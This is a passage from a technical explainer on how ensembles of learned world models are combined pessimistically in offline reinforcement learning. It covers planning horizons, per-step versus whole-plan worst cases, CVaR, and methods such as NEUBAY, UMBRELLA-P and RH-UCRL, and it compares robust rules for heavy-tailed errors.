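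The difference also showed up in benchmarks, although the versions differed by only two lines of code. In mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross, both kinds of shared target failed completely with either four or 64 networks, while independent targets beat the best earlier results at both sizes. On the D4RL running and hopping robots, the shared minimum did as well as independent targets with four networks, but with 64 it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. This looks at odds with the success of An and colleagues' large ensembles. They may have done better because they chose the number of networks separately for each task, since the lowest of 64 predictions may be too pessimistic for some datasets and about right for others.

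Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested ensemble size on its own, with independent targets and an LCB. On the running and hopping robots, 64 networks did no better than four. In the largest mazes they did clearly better, scoring 72.6 against 46.8 on one dataset and 71.4 against 58.2 on the other. The researchers suggest that a large ensemble helps when the recorded behaviour is varied, as it was in the mazes, and adds little when the data resemble demonstrations of a single skill. They picked the best settings for each size, which favours the small ensemble because its results depended more on those settings.

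These maze experiments used λ values of 4 and 8. With four networks, Samuelson's inequality puts the lowest prediction at most 1.73 standard deviations below the mean, so both settings were much more pessimistic than using the lowest prediction. With 64 networks the limit is 7.94, which is still just below a λ of 8. Large penalties can evidently still give good results when the members learn independently, at least on tasks like these, where the researchers could tune λ by testing policies in the simulator.

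Separate networks take a lot of compute, so Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried three lighter designs from image classification and similar fields. In the simplest, all the members share one network up to its last layer, which produces N separate predictions. With 64 members, this trained eight times as fast as separate networks. But in the mazes, all three designs were unreliable and failed with most settings. The formulas for the LCB and the minimum count a shared network's 64 predictions as 64 members, but those predictions disagree much less than those of 64 separate networks would.

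For ensembles of world models, Lu and colleagues found no single best size.

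## What happens as the planning horizon grows?

A predicted return is a sum over H steps, so the ensemble members' disagreement about it builds up step by step. How fast it builds up depends on whether a member that overestimates the reward at one step tends to overestimate it at the next. A λ that suits a ten-step plan can therefore be far too large or too small for a hundred-step plan.

### How fast each penalty grows

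Suppose the members' predictions of the reward at each step have standard deviation σ. A planner can measure this disagreement at every step and add up the results, or it can measure the spread of the K members' total returns.

- The per-step standard deviations always add up to Hσ.
- If a member's errors at different steps are independent, their variances add. The total return then has a variance of Hσ² and a standard deviation of √H × σ.
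- If each member makes the same error at every step, its total error is H times as large. The standard deviation of the return is then Hσ and its variance is H²σ².

The table shows the results for σ = 1.

| Horizon | Sum of per-step deviations | Deviation of the return, independent errors | Deviation of the return, persistent errors | Variance of the return, independent errors | Variance of the return, persistent errors |
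|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

With independent errors and a horizon of 100, the summed penalty is ten times the deviation of the return. Real errors usually lie between independence and perfect correlation. If a member's errors at neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the deviation of the return at H = 100 is about 41 times the one-step deviation.

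Discounting limits this growth. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an infinite horizon, the sum of the per-step standard deviations levels off at 100σ, and the standard deviation of the return levels off at 7.1σ if the errors are independent.

The return also grows with H, so the result depends on which grows faster. Suppose a familiar plan earns exactly 1 per step and an unfamiliar plan earns 1.2 per step on average, with σ = 0.3. The next table uses λ = 1.

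| Penalty | Unfamiliar plan's lead | Planner picks the unfamiliar plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of per-step deviations | −0.1H | never |
| LCB on the return, independent errors | 0.2H − 0.3√H | from 3 steps upwards |
| LCB on the return, persistent errors | −0.1H | never |
| Variance of the return, independent errors | 0.11H | always |
| Variance of the return, persistent errors | 0.2H − 0.09H² | only up to 2 steps |

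When the errors are independent, the LCB becomes less conservative over long horizons, as it should. After 100 steps, the unfamiliar plan leads by 20 points on average, and the members' totals have a standard deviation of only 3. With persistent errors, that standard deviation is 30, so the same lead is much less certain. The spread of the returns distinguishes these two cases, but the sum of per-step deviations is the same in both.

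#### Errors that carry over

Each error discussed so far affected only one reward, but an error in the predicted state also changes the member's later predictions. Suppose a robot's reward at each step is its position in centimetres, and each member adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 cm to the position at every step. After 100 steps, the standard deviation across members is 10 cm for position and 582 for total return.

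The tenfold gap then almost disappears, because the per-step deviations along the members' separate rollouts add up to 671. A penalty like MOPO's depends only on predictions of the next state from one shared simulated state. These predictions differ by 1 cm at each step, so the penalty totals 100, now much smaller than the deviation of the return.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, prove a general upper bound on how much a policy's return can differ between two models. The bound is 2r/(1 − γ)² times the average distance between the models' predictions, where r is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps when γ is 0.99. The bound grows with the square of this horizon because an error can happen at any step and can affect all the rewards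 that follow.

### One worst case, or a new one at every step

Suppose one member predicts a reward of 0 and then 10, and another predicts 10 and then 0. Both predict a return of 10, so the whole-plan minimum is 10. The minimum at each step is 0, so the per-step minimum adds up to 0, a return that neither member predicts.

Under whole-plan aggregation, the imaginary opponent from the comparison of the rules picks one member and has to keep it, while under per-step aggregation it may switch at every step. It can also choose not to switch, so the per-step score can't be higher than the whole-plan score. With five members and 100 steps, the per-step opponent can choose from about 10⁷⁰ sequences of members.

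The LCB behaves the same way. In the example, the standard deviation is 5 at each step, so with λ = 1 the per-step LCBs add up to 0, while the LCB on the return is 10. For the LCB, CVaR and the minimum, subadditivity guarantees that separate scores for each step's reward never add up to more than the score of the return. The variance penalty has no such guarantee. With persistent errors and 100 steps, the per-step variances add up to 100σ², while the variance of the return is 10,000σ², so the per-step penalty is a hundred times smaller.

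In robust control, which plans for the worst model in a given set, free switching is called rectangularity. A set of models is rectangular if the opponent can choose the worst behaviour in each state independently of its choices in other states. The permitted combinations then form a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is the product of two intervals.

Whether it makes sense to let an opponent switch between members during a plan depends on what the members disagree about. If a robot carries a load of unknown weight, each member may assume a different weight. An opponent who can switch makes the load heavy on every climb and light wherever the wheels need grip. A real load's weight stays the same, so the planner is guarding against something impossible. A rectangular set is a better match for patches of ice that come and go, because those conditions can change during the plan.

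Rectangular sets are popular partly because they simplify the computation. An algorithm can find the worst case one step at a time, working backward from the last step, and the best action depends only on the current state. With a single worst case for the whole plan, the best action also depends on how much reward each ensemble member has predicted so far. This dependence is an obstacle to policy training, but a planner that samples candidate plans can handle it easily by keeping K running totals, one per member.

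### CVaR at every step

CVaR becomes much stricter when a planner applies it repeatedly. If a plan earns 0 or 10 at each step with equal probability, and α is 0.5, CVaR at one step is 0.

| Horizon | Average return | CVaR of the whole return | CVaR at every step, added up | Chance of a return that low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 50 | 38 | 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 100 | 500 | 460 | 0 | less than 1 in 10³⁰ |

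With α = 0.5, CVaR of the whole return lets the opponent raise the probability of any trajectory by a factor of at most 1/α = 2. Applied at every step, CVaR allows that factor each time, so a trajectory's probability can rise 1,024-fold over ten steps. An engineer who chooses α = 0.5 to plan for the worse half of outcomes is instead planning for roughly the worst thousandth after ten steps, and for outcomes with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ after a hundred. Keeping the total factor below 10 requires a per-step α of at least about 0.79 for ten steps and 0.977 for a hundred.

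Repeated CVaR is not always stricter, though. An algorithm can also work backwards, applying CVaR at each step to the scores of what comes next. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a certain return of 60 or to a gamble that pays 0 a quarter of the time and 100 otherwise. With α = 0.5, the gamble scores 50. It is the worse result of the toss, so the repeated score is also 50. CVaR of the whole return is stricter, at 45, because the worst half of all returns combines the gamble's 0 with part of the certain 60. Such exceptions are possible when later risks depend on earlier outcomes.

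### Redrawing the member or keeping it

PETS has two ways to assign ensemble members to its simulated particles. TS1 randomly picks a new member for each particle at every step, while TS∞ keeps the same member for each particle throughout the rollout.

Suppose five members predict that a robot will advance 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres per step, and the reward is the distance travelled. After 100 steps, a large number of rollouts gives these results:

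| Sampling | Average return | Standard deviation | CVaR (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one member (TS∞) | 100 | 14.1 | 80 |
| Redraw at every step (TS1) | 100 | 1.4 | 98 |

Redrawing the member at each step leaves the average unchanged, so it makes no difference to PETS in this example. It reduces the CVaR deduction from 20 to 2, because a rollout that mixes members at random contains about as many slow steps as fast ones, and the errors mostly cancel. Redrawing therefore makes persistent errors look independent. If each member's errors are independent from step to step, redrawing and keeping the same member both give a spread that grows with √H.

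Keeping the same ensemble member throughout a rollout also lets the planner average each member's rollouts, which separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The planner also gets a total return for each member, which the whole-plan LCB and worst-member rule require. However, sampling is still limited by having only five distinct models.

Ni and colleagues also keep the same ensemble member throughout each rollout, because the agent faces one real environment, which doesn't turn into another one halfway through an episode.

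### An argument for the stricter version

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) found a setting in which taking the worst case at each step worked better. Their robot is uncertain about its reward function, not about how the world behaves. A designer writes a reward function with certain environments in mind, and the robot treats it as evidence of what she wants. The robot then infers a distribution over possible reward functions and samples from it.

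The test environment is a grid called Lavaland, where the robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer's training map has no lava, but lava covers 5 per cent of the test map. Reward functions that penalise lava and ones that do not both fit what the designer wrote, so the samples include both. The robot then plans for the worst sampled reward function, chosen either once for the whole path or again at every step.

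In a preliminary comparison, the per-step version was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the number of samples was small. Under the per-step minimum, one sample that penalises lava is enough to protect the robot from lava, and a different sample can protect it from another hazard. The whole-path minimum instead needs a single sample to represent the worst case for every type of terrain.

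To see how large the effect could be, suppose there are four hazards and each of ten samples independently flags each hazard with probability 0.3. The chance that every hazard is flagged by at least one sample is 89 per cent. The chance that at least one of the ten samples flags all four hazards is 8 per cent, and raising that to 89 per cent would take about 270 samples.

The whole-path rule still penalizes a path that crosses only lava if at least one sample gives lava a low value. But on a mixed path, that sample's higher values for other cells can cancel out the penalty. Suppose a path crosses one lava cell and ten dirt cells. One sample gives lava −10 and each dirt cell 2, for a total of 10. Another gives lava 0 and each dirt cell 0.5, for a total of 5. The whole-path minimum is 5, which comes from the sample that gives lava no penalty. The per-step minimum is −10 + 5 = −5. On longer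 paths, a sample's values for the other cells can more easily outweigh its low value for one cell.

The same reasoning applies to world models. If one member has learned about ice and another about ledges, a per-step minimum uses what both have learned, which partly makes up for a small ensemble. However, the penalty keeps growing with H even when the members' errors would cancel. The experiment is modest evidence, since it was an internal test to choose a planning method and nobody varied the number of samples to check the explanation.

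Part of the difficulty in Lavaland is also specific to uncertain rewards. Adding a constant to a reward function does not change what the designer wants, but it can change which sample is the worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to choose a common reference point for all the samples, and their results depended on which one they chose. World models that predict the same reward in the same units do not have this problem.

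### UMBRELLA-P and RH-UCRL

Two methods from 2021 apply a worst case differently. UMBRELLA-P selects one ensemble member for a whole planning round, while RH-UCRL lets an opponent choose the worst plausible next state at every step.

*UMBRELLA* (Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner for self-driving cars that learns from recorded traffic. The planner simulates many trajectories, using a single ensemble member for the whole of each one. It also keeps a random variable that represents the other drivers' behaviour fixed during each trajectory, because real drivers rarely change their style from second to second. The standard planner averages the actions of all the trajectories, giving more weight to those with higher returns.

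The pessimistic version, UMBRELLA-P, adds up the returns of all the trajectories that belong to each member. It then keeps only the trajectories of the member with the lowest sum. This differs from the worst-member rule, which looks for the worst member separately for each plan. Suppose two members had both scored the same two plans:

| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 |
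| Y | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Sum | 14 | 15 | |

Member 1 has the lower sum, so a planner that uses only that member selects plan X, whereas the worst-member rule selects plan Y. UMBRELLA-P plans with the member whose predictions are most pessimistic overall, but another member may predict a worse outcome for a particular plan.

Diehl and colleagues tested both versions on a busy motorway, using recorded traffic, and on a left turn across a simulated junction. The table gives the success rates.

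| Test | UMBRELLA | UMBRELLA-P |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 60% | 53% |
| Junction, familiar starting positions | 63% | 50% |
| Junction, new starting positions | 43% | 53% |

Pessimism seems to help only in unfamiliar situations, where it is meant to. But each junction test had just 30 scenarios, so the differences amount to four scenarios in one test and three in the other, which could easily be chance. The motorway result is partly due to the test's design, because the recorded cars could not react to the simulated one. UMBRELLA-P changed lanes less often, so cars behind ran into it more often.

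RH-UCRL gives the opponent much more freedom. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) designed it in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that can collect its own data while an adversary disturbs it, for example by making the road icy. For a pessimistic estimate, the algorithm lets the opponent shift the model's average prediction of the next state anywhere within a confidence band. The width of the band depends on the model's epistemic uncertainty in that state. The opponent chooses the shift separately in each state, so the set of models is rectangular.

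During training, the agent chooses its policy using the most favourable plausible dynamics, so that it explores, rather than planning against this opponent. The algorithm uses the pessimistic estimate to train the adversary, and at the end it returns the policy with the highest pessimistic score.

Curi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the agent's regret, its total shortfall during training compared with the best robust policy. The bound contains the factor (Cβ)^H, where H is the planning horizon, β sets the width of the confidence band, and C, which exceeds 1, depends on how strongly small changes in one state affect the next. If Cβ is 2, extending the horizon from 10 to 20 steps multiplies this factor by 1,024. Small shifts at successive steps can amplify one another, and the bound covers the worst combination, so actual regret may be far lower.

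In experiments with simulated robots, RH-UCRL had clearly better worst-case returns against a trained adversary than competing methods, and it was the only one to find a robust policy for balancing a pendulum. The comparison did not include a version of RH-UCRL with a whole-plan opponent, so it does not show whether per-step freedom helped. When the researchers tested robustness to a robot's mass, they did restrict the adversary to one value that could not depend on the state, a sensible choice because mass stays constant.

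### Do long rollouts need a penalty?

The usual view in offline reinforcement learning is that model errors compound, so an agent should use short rollouts, a penalty, or both. MOPO used short rollouts, Lu and colleagues used longer, tuned ones, and MOReL used rollouts of up to 500 steps, all with a penalty. In a paper that first appeared in December 2025, Ni and colleagues challenge this view with NEUBAY, which simulates hundreds of steps without a penalty for ensemble disagreement.

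#### The edge-of-reach argument

Part of their case comes from a problem that Sims and colleagues described in 2024. An algorithm that trains on five-step rollouts uses a value network to estimate the return after the fifth step. Some states, which Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states, appear only at the very end of rollouts. The algorithm uses their values to train the values of earlier states, but never corrects the edge-of-reach values. If the network overestimates one of them, the error spreads to earlier states, and the policy learns to steer towards the overvalued state.

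This overestimation can happen even if the world model is perfect. All the members of an ideal ensemble would agree, so a penalty on disagreement would be zero, and the overestimation would remain. Penalties in earlier methods may therefore have helped for a different reason than their designers thought. As a remedy, Sims and colleagues kept rollouts short and used a pessimistic ensemble of value networks.

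A longer rollout also helps, because discounting shrinks the final value's contribution. Ni and colleagues show that the error in the first state's value is at most the discounted sum of the errors made in updating the values along the rollout, plus γ^H times the error in the final state's value. Suppose the network estimates a final state's value at 500 when the true value is 100. With γ = 0.99, this error of 400 adds 380 to the first state's value if the rollout is five steps long, 146 if it is 100 steps long, and less than 3 if it is 500 steps long. The rest of the estimate comes from simulated rewards, so the world model must be accurate enough to predict them.

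#### How NEUBAY works

NEUBAY maximises the average return over an ensemble, treating its members as a sample of the models that fit the data. It also gives the agent a memory, so that after deployment the agent can work out which of those models resembles the real environment.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two slot machines. The recorded data contain 1,000 pulls of the first machine, which pays out half the time, and none of the second. The ensemble's disagreement about the second machine is about ten times as large as its disagreement about the first, so an agent with a heavy penalty never tries the second. The agent without a penalty tries it briefly and then settles on the better machine, so it loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

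For robots, a round of training goes as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a random moment from the recorded data, together with everything that happened before it in that episode.
2. It picks one of 100 world models and keeps it for the whole rollout.
3. The policy acts on the basis of the full history, and the model predicts each reward and next state.
4. The rollout stops when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found anywhere in the recorded data, or when the episode ends.
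5. The algorithm trains the policy and the value network on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps.

Disagreement thus still determines how long the agent relies on the simulation. Unlike MOReL, NEUBAY does not penalize stopping and uses the value network's estimate from there on. The researchers' definition of conservatism also excludes general safeguards against overestimation that ordinary online methods use.

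The world models contain layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals to a fixed size. This limits how far a predicted state can move in one step, so the total movement grows at most in proportion to the planning horizon H. In a half-cheetah test without layer normalisation, the predicted states began to diverge after about ten steps.

Most of the tasks have episodes of 1,000 steps. In 21 of these 23 tasks, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollout was between 256 and 1,000 steps.

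#### Scores and failures

The researchers tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. NeoRL uses the same three running robots as D4RL but has less varied data. Adroit is a set of tasks for a robotic hand. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot moves through mazes and receives a reward only at the goal. The other methods in the table all use some form of explicit pessimism.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival with a world model |
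|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY was therefore behind on every benchmark, though only slightly on the first. It still had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. On the walker's medium dataset it scored 106.4, and the previous best was 95.5.

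The method did best where the recorded behaviour was poor or varied. It was among the top methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 with moderately varied data, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow data. On the hopper's medium dataset it scored 54.2, while several pessimistic methods exceeded 100. Scores could also vary widely between runs. On the hopper's random dataset, the average was 24.5 and the standard deviation was 28.5. The researchers attribute the poor results in the mazes to narrow data, frequent contact between the robot and its surroundings, and rare rewards.

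Two of NEUBAY's settings were tuned for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which an offline agent cannot do. Competing methods were also tuned this way.

The long rollouts clearly mattered. The next table shows the results of stopping rollouts at a lower level of disagreement, which made them shorter. It leaves out the Adroit and AntMaze datasets where the scores were zero.

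| Benchmark | Highest recorded level | 99.9th percentile | 99th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running robots | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL running robots | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

When scores collapsed, the value network's estimates were far above the policy's actual returns, as expected from the edge-of-reach argument. Memory mattered less on the running robots than in the mazes. Without it, the D4RL average fell to 75.8 and the NeoRL average rose to 66.8, while the maze score fell from 43.2 to 1.3.

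#### Adding a penalty to NEUBAY

Ni and colleagues also subtracted λ times the ensemble's disagreement from each simulated reward, after dividing the disagreement by its average in the recorded data.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running robots | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL running robots | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
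| Adroit | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

No single penalty weight λ raised the average score on any benchmark by more than a fraction of a point. Choosing the best λ for each dataset, however, produced some large gains. The hopper's score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 on the medium dataset and from 24.5 to 48.2 on the random dataset. A penalty is therefore worth considering when the data is narrow.

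The test was also somewhat unfair to penalties, because it used the settings that had worked best without one. It covered only a penalty summed over the steps, which grows with H whether or not the errors cancel. Over several hundred steps, an LCB on the total return could be much milder. NEUBAY already uses one ensemble member for each rollout, so each simulated return comes from a single model, but an LCB would need several members to simulate the same policy from the same starting point. Nobody has reported that comparison for NEUBAY.

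Ni and colleagues discuss ADM-v2, a method another group developed at about the same time, whose results favour the traditional view. It simulates entire episodes of up to 1,000 steps and does use a penalty. Very long rollouts helped it most when the penalty was strong, but could lower its performance when the penalty was light. The two results are compatible because ADM-v2 does not cut rollouts short when disagreement rises. Long rollouts seem to need some protection against model errors, but a stopping rule can provide it instead of a penalty, at least when the data are varied enough.

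Both methods train a policy in advance. The edge-of-reach argument applies to a planner that searches at run time only if the planner adds a value estimate at the end of each rollout, as UMBRELLA does. Without that estimate, there is no end-of-rollout value error for discounting to shrink. A longer horizon then lets the planner consider later consequences, but it also gives the model's errors more time to build up.

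## What if errors are heavy-tailed, or shared by every member?

The calculations for small ensembles mostly assumed normally distributed errors, which are almost never extreme. If the errors are heavy-tailed, one member will occasionally be wildly wrong. The damage depends on whether that member wrongly predicts a loss (a false alarm) or a gain (a false hope).

### False alarms

Suppose a plan's true return is 0. Four of five members predict 0 and the fifth predicts a loss of M. The mean is −0.2M and the standard deviation is 0.4M. With the same settings as before (λ = 1 for the LCB, λ = 0.1 for the variance penalty and α = 0.4), the scores are:

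| Rule | Score | M = 10 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.2M | −2 | −20 | −200 |
| CVaR | −0.5M | −5 | −50 | −500 |
| LCB | −0.6M | −6 | −60 | −600 |
| Worst member | −M | −10 | −100 | −1,000 |
| Variance penalty | −0.2M − 0.016M² | −3.6 | −180 | −16,200 |

Under the variance penalty, a single extreme value can decide the whole ranking. When one member in five predicts a loss of M, the penalty subtracts 0.16λM² on top of the mean's loss. It is the mildest of the four pessimistic rules at M = 10, but the squared term makes it the harshest above M = 50. At M = 1,000, it ranks a certain loss of 16,000 above the plan.

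World models raise false alarms. In *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), which describes a driving agent, the world model predicted ordinary rewards well but gave too much probability to extremely negative ones, so it overestimated how often the car would crash or leave the road. When a planner searches over hundreds of similar plans, one false alarm does little harm, because the planner can choose another plan. A false alarm does serious harm if it covers every good plan, as it would if the model overestimated the danger of overtaking in general.

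### False hopes

Now suppose that some members wrongly predict a gain of G and the others correctly predict 0.

| Members that predict G | Mean | LCB | CVaR | Worst member | Variance penalty, G = 10 | Variance penalty, G = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2G | −0.2G | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −140 |
| 2 | 0.4G | −0.09G | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | −200 |
| 3 | 0.6G | 0.11G | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | −180 |
| 4 | 0.8G | 0.4G | 0.5G | 0 | 6.4 | −80 |
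| 5 | G | G | G | G | 10 | 100 |

One mistaken member is enough to raise the mean. It takes three to raise the LCB, four to raise CVaR and all five to raise the worst-member score.

Under the variance penalty, the number of mistaken members needed to raise a plan's score depends on the size of the false gain, G. One mistaken member raises the score if G is below 12.5, and four raise it if G is below 50. Above those limits the score falls, but if all five members make the same mistake, it rises however large G is. The penalty can also lower the score when a large gain is real. If a plan will earn 100 and only one member fails to predict this, the plan scores −80.

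### Why no rule resists both

Suppose four members predict a return of 0 for a plan and one predicts −100. The true return could be 0, with one member wrong, or −100, with four members sharing the same error. The planner sees the same five predictions either way, so a rule that scores the plan at 0 could be correct or 100 too high.

A rule withstands a given number of false alarms if they cannot lower its score, however large they are, and a given number of false hopes if they cannot raise it. For any rule that combines K members, these two numbers can add up to at most K − 1. If they added up to K, some row of predictions could be explained by either false alarms or false hopes, and the rule would have to give that row two different scores.

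| Rule, five members | False alarms withstood | False hopes withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Variance penalty | 0 | 0 if the gain is small, 4 if it is large |
| LCB (λ = 1) | 0 | 2 |
| CVaR (α = 0.4) | 0 | 3 |
| Worst member | 0 | 4 |
| Second-lowest member | 1 | 3 |
| Median (the middle prediction) | 2 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean (without the highest and lowest) | 1 | 1 |

The best split depends on which mistake does more harm. For a planner that searches, this is usually the false hope, because it can put a bad plan at the top of a long list, while a false alarm removes just one plan from it.

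### Search makes heavy tails worse

Normal errors beyond 6 standard deviations are more than a million times rarer than those beyond 3. Many heavy-tailed errors instead follow a power law, in which the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to x^(−a). If a = 3, doubling x makes larger errors only eight times rarer.

The highest of many predictions is biased upwards, and heavy-tailed errors make that bias much larger. The next table gives the average of the largest of n independent errors. Both distributions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the power law is a Pareto distribution with exponent 3.

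| Candidate plans | Normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 32.0 |

A heavy tail hardly changes the largest error among ten plans, but among 10,000 it makes the largest error eight times what a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would give. Designers therefore cannot judge the danger from a test on only a few plans.

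In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a limit on how much an ensemble overestimates the candidate it scores highest, provided the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. They study AI models that judge written answers, but the mathematics applies to any ensemble whose average score picks the winner. Apart from an offset common to all n candidates, the average overestimate of the winner is at most √(2v ln n), where v measures the size of the error in the ensemble's average score. If the errors follow a power law with tail exponent a, the largest error grows roughly as n^(1/a), which eventually exceeds any such limit.

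#### What each rule does to the tail

The worst-member rule overrates a plan by x only if every member does. If the members' errors are independent, that probability is

x^(−a) × x^(−a) × … (K times) = x^(−Ka)

If the members' errors are independent and each has an upper-tail exponent of a, the error of the lowest of K predictions has an upper-tail exponent of Ka. With a = 3 and five members, the exponent is 15. If each member has a one in a thousand chance of overrating a plan by 10 or more, the chance that all five do is 10⁻¹⁵.

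Averaging helps much less when errors are heavy-tailed, because a single huge error can make the average too high. The average of five members is too high by 10 if one member is too high by 50, which happens with a probability of about 5 × 50⁻³, or 1 in 25,000. An error of 10 is therefore 25 times rarer in the average than in a single member, but the tail exponent is still 3.

For the other rules, the exponent is *a* multiplied by the number of members that must be wrong together. The table assumes *a* = 3 and five independent members.

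| Rule | Exponent for large overestimates | Exponent for large underestimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 6 |
| LCB (λ = 1) | 9 | 3 |
| Median | 9 | 9 |
| CVaR (α = 0.4) | 12 | 3 |
| Worst member | 15 | 3 |
| Variance penalty | above 15 | 1.5 |

A higher exponent makes extreme values rarer. When a search considers a thousand times as many plans, the largest overestimate eventually grows about tenfold under the mean and 1.6-fold under the worst-member rule. The variance penalty is the safest rule against very large overestimates, because they occur only when all five members make large, nearly equal errors. But it also squares every large error, which halves the exponent for underestimates and gives the score infinite variance, even though the members' own errors have finite variance.

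Both the exponents and the product formula assume that the members' errors are independent. If part of the error is shared by all members and has an exponent of 3, large overestimates have an exponent of 3 under every rule in the table.

### Which scores settle down as the ensemble grows?

A planner can compute every score from five numbers, whatever their distribution. But with heavy tails, a larger ensemble may not bring the score closer to a fixed value.

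- The mean needs a finite mean, so a must be above 1.
- The LCB and the variance penalty need a finite variance, so a must be above 2.
- CVaR needs a finite mean only in the lower tail, because predictions above its cut-off do not enter the score.
- The worst-member score keeps falling as members join unless the predictions have a lower limit. Even its average over many ensembles of one size is finite only if the lower tail has a finite mean.
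- The median and a trimmed mean that always drops the same fraction need neither.

With a = 1.5, for instance, the mean converges as the ensemble grows, but the standard deviation increases roughly as K^(1/6), so an ensemble of 500 typically has about twice the standard deviation of an ensemble of five. An LCB with a fixed λ therefore becomes stricter just because the ensemble is larger. In many tasks the rewards are bounded, which limits the tail and makes all these quantities finite. But if the tail extends to a return of −10,000, five members are too few to estimate them usefully.

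#### Estimating CVaR

A heavy lower tail makes CVaR hard to estimate. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, work out how many samples the estimate needs. They state their results for losses and use α for the confidence level. The results are converted here so that α is again the tail fraction.

For light tails, they average the worst samples in the usual way. For heavy tails, they assume that the average of |X|^p is below a known number u, for some p above 1 and at most 2. A power law meets this condition if its exponent is above p. Their estimator leaves out the i-th sample if its loss exceeds

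(u × i / ln(1/δ))^(1/p)

where δ is a small probability chosen beforehand. With u = 100, p = 2 and δ = 0.05, a loss of 50 doesn't count if it occurs among the first 74 samples, but counts from the 75th onwards. A rare huge value therefore cannot dominate a small sample, and the limit rises as more data come in.

With n independent samples, the probability that the estimate is wrong by more than ε is then at most

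8 × exp(−c × n × (αε)^(p/(p−1)))

where c depends on the distribution. The probability shrinks exponentially with n, as it does for light tails, but the exponent on αε makes precision more expensive. To halve the error at the same level of confidence, the planner needs 4 times as many samples if p is 2, 8 times as many if p is 1.5 and 64 times as many if p is 1.2. Halving α costs the same. Since c is usually unknown, the formula describes how the requirement grows but not how many rollouts are enough.

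The theorem is useful for rollouts within one world model, where drawing thousands of samples takes little compute, but it is of little use for the K members' average returns. In the example, a loss of 50 predicted by one of five members would never count, although it is the kind of warning a pessimistic planner is meant to act on.

### The median and the trimmed mean

Statisticians often handle outliers with the median or a trimmed mean. *Robust Combining of Disparate Classifiers through Order Statistics* applies both to ensembles and notes that trimming, unlike fixed weights, can leave out different members in each case, so nobody has to know in advance which member is unreliable.

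Experiments in other fields support the median when a minority of the inputs is wrong:

- *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) studies robots that combine several overlapping proposals for their next action, some of them deliberately corrupted. In 53,704 time steps with few enough corrupted proposals, the median never left the range of the sound ones. The mean left it in 81 to 93 per cent of them. With more corruption the guarantee lapses, but the median still strayed much less far than the mean.
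- In *Reward Bonuses with Gain Scheduling Inspired by Iterative Deepening Search* (2022), taking the median of several value networks clearly improved learning on a simulated double pendulum, while taking their mean hardly helped.
- *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) reports that equally weighted means and medians scored about the same most of the time, but the mean occasionally failed badly. The median's forecasts, however, tended to be lower, so the true numbers exceeded them more often.

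That tendency matters more to a planner than to most forecasters. *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) explains that the median and the mean can estimate different things. If a measurement gives the right value φ with probability q and some other value V the rest of the time, the mean approaches qφ + (1 − q)V, while the median approaches φ, provided q is above one half. This is ideal if V comes from a broken sensor. But if the robot on the ledge has a 10 per cent chance of falling, the median discards the fall as noise and gives a return of 10, the same as for a safe crossing.

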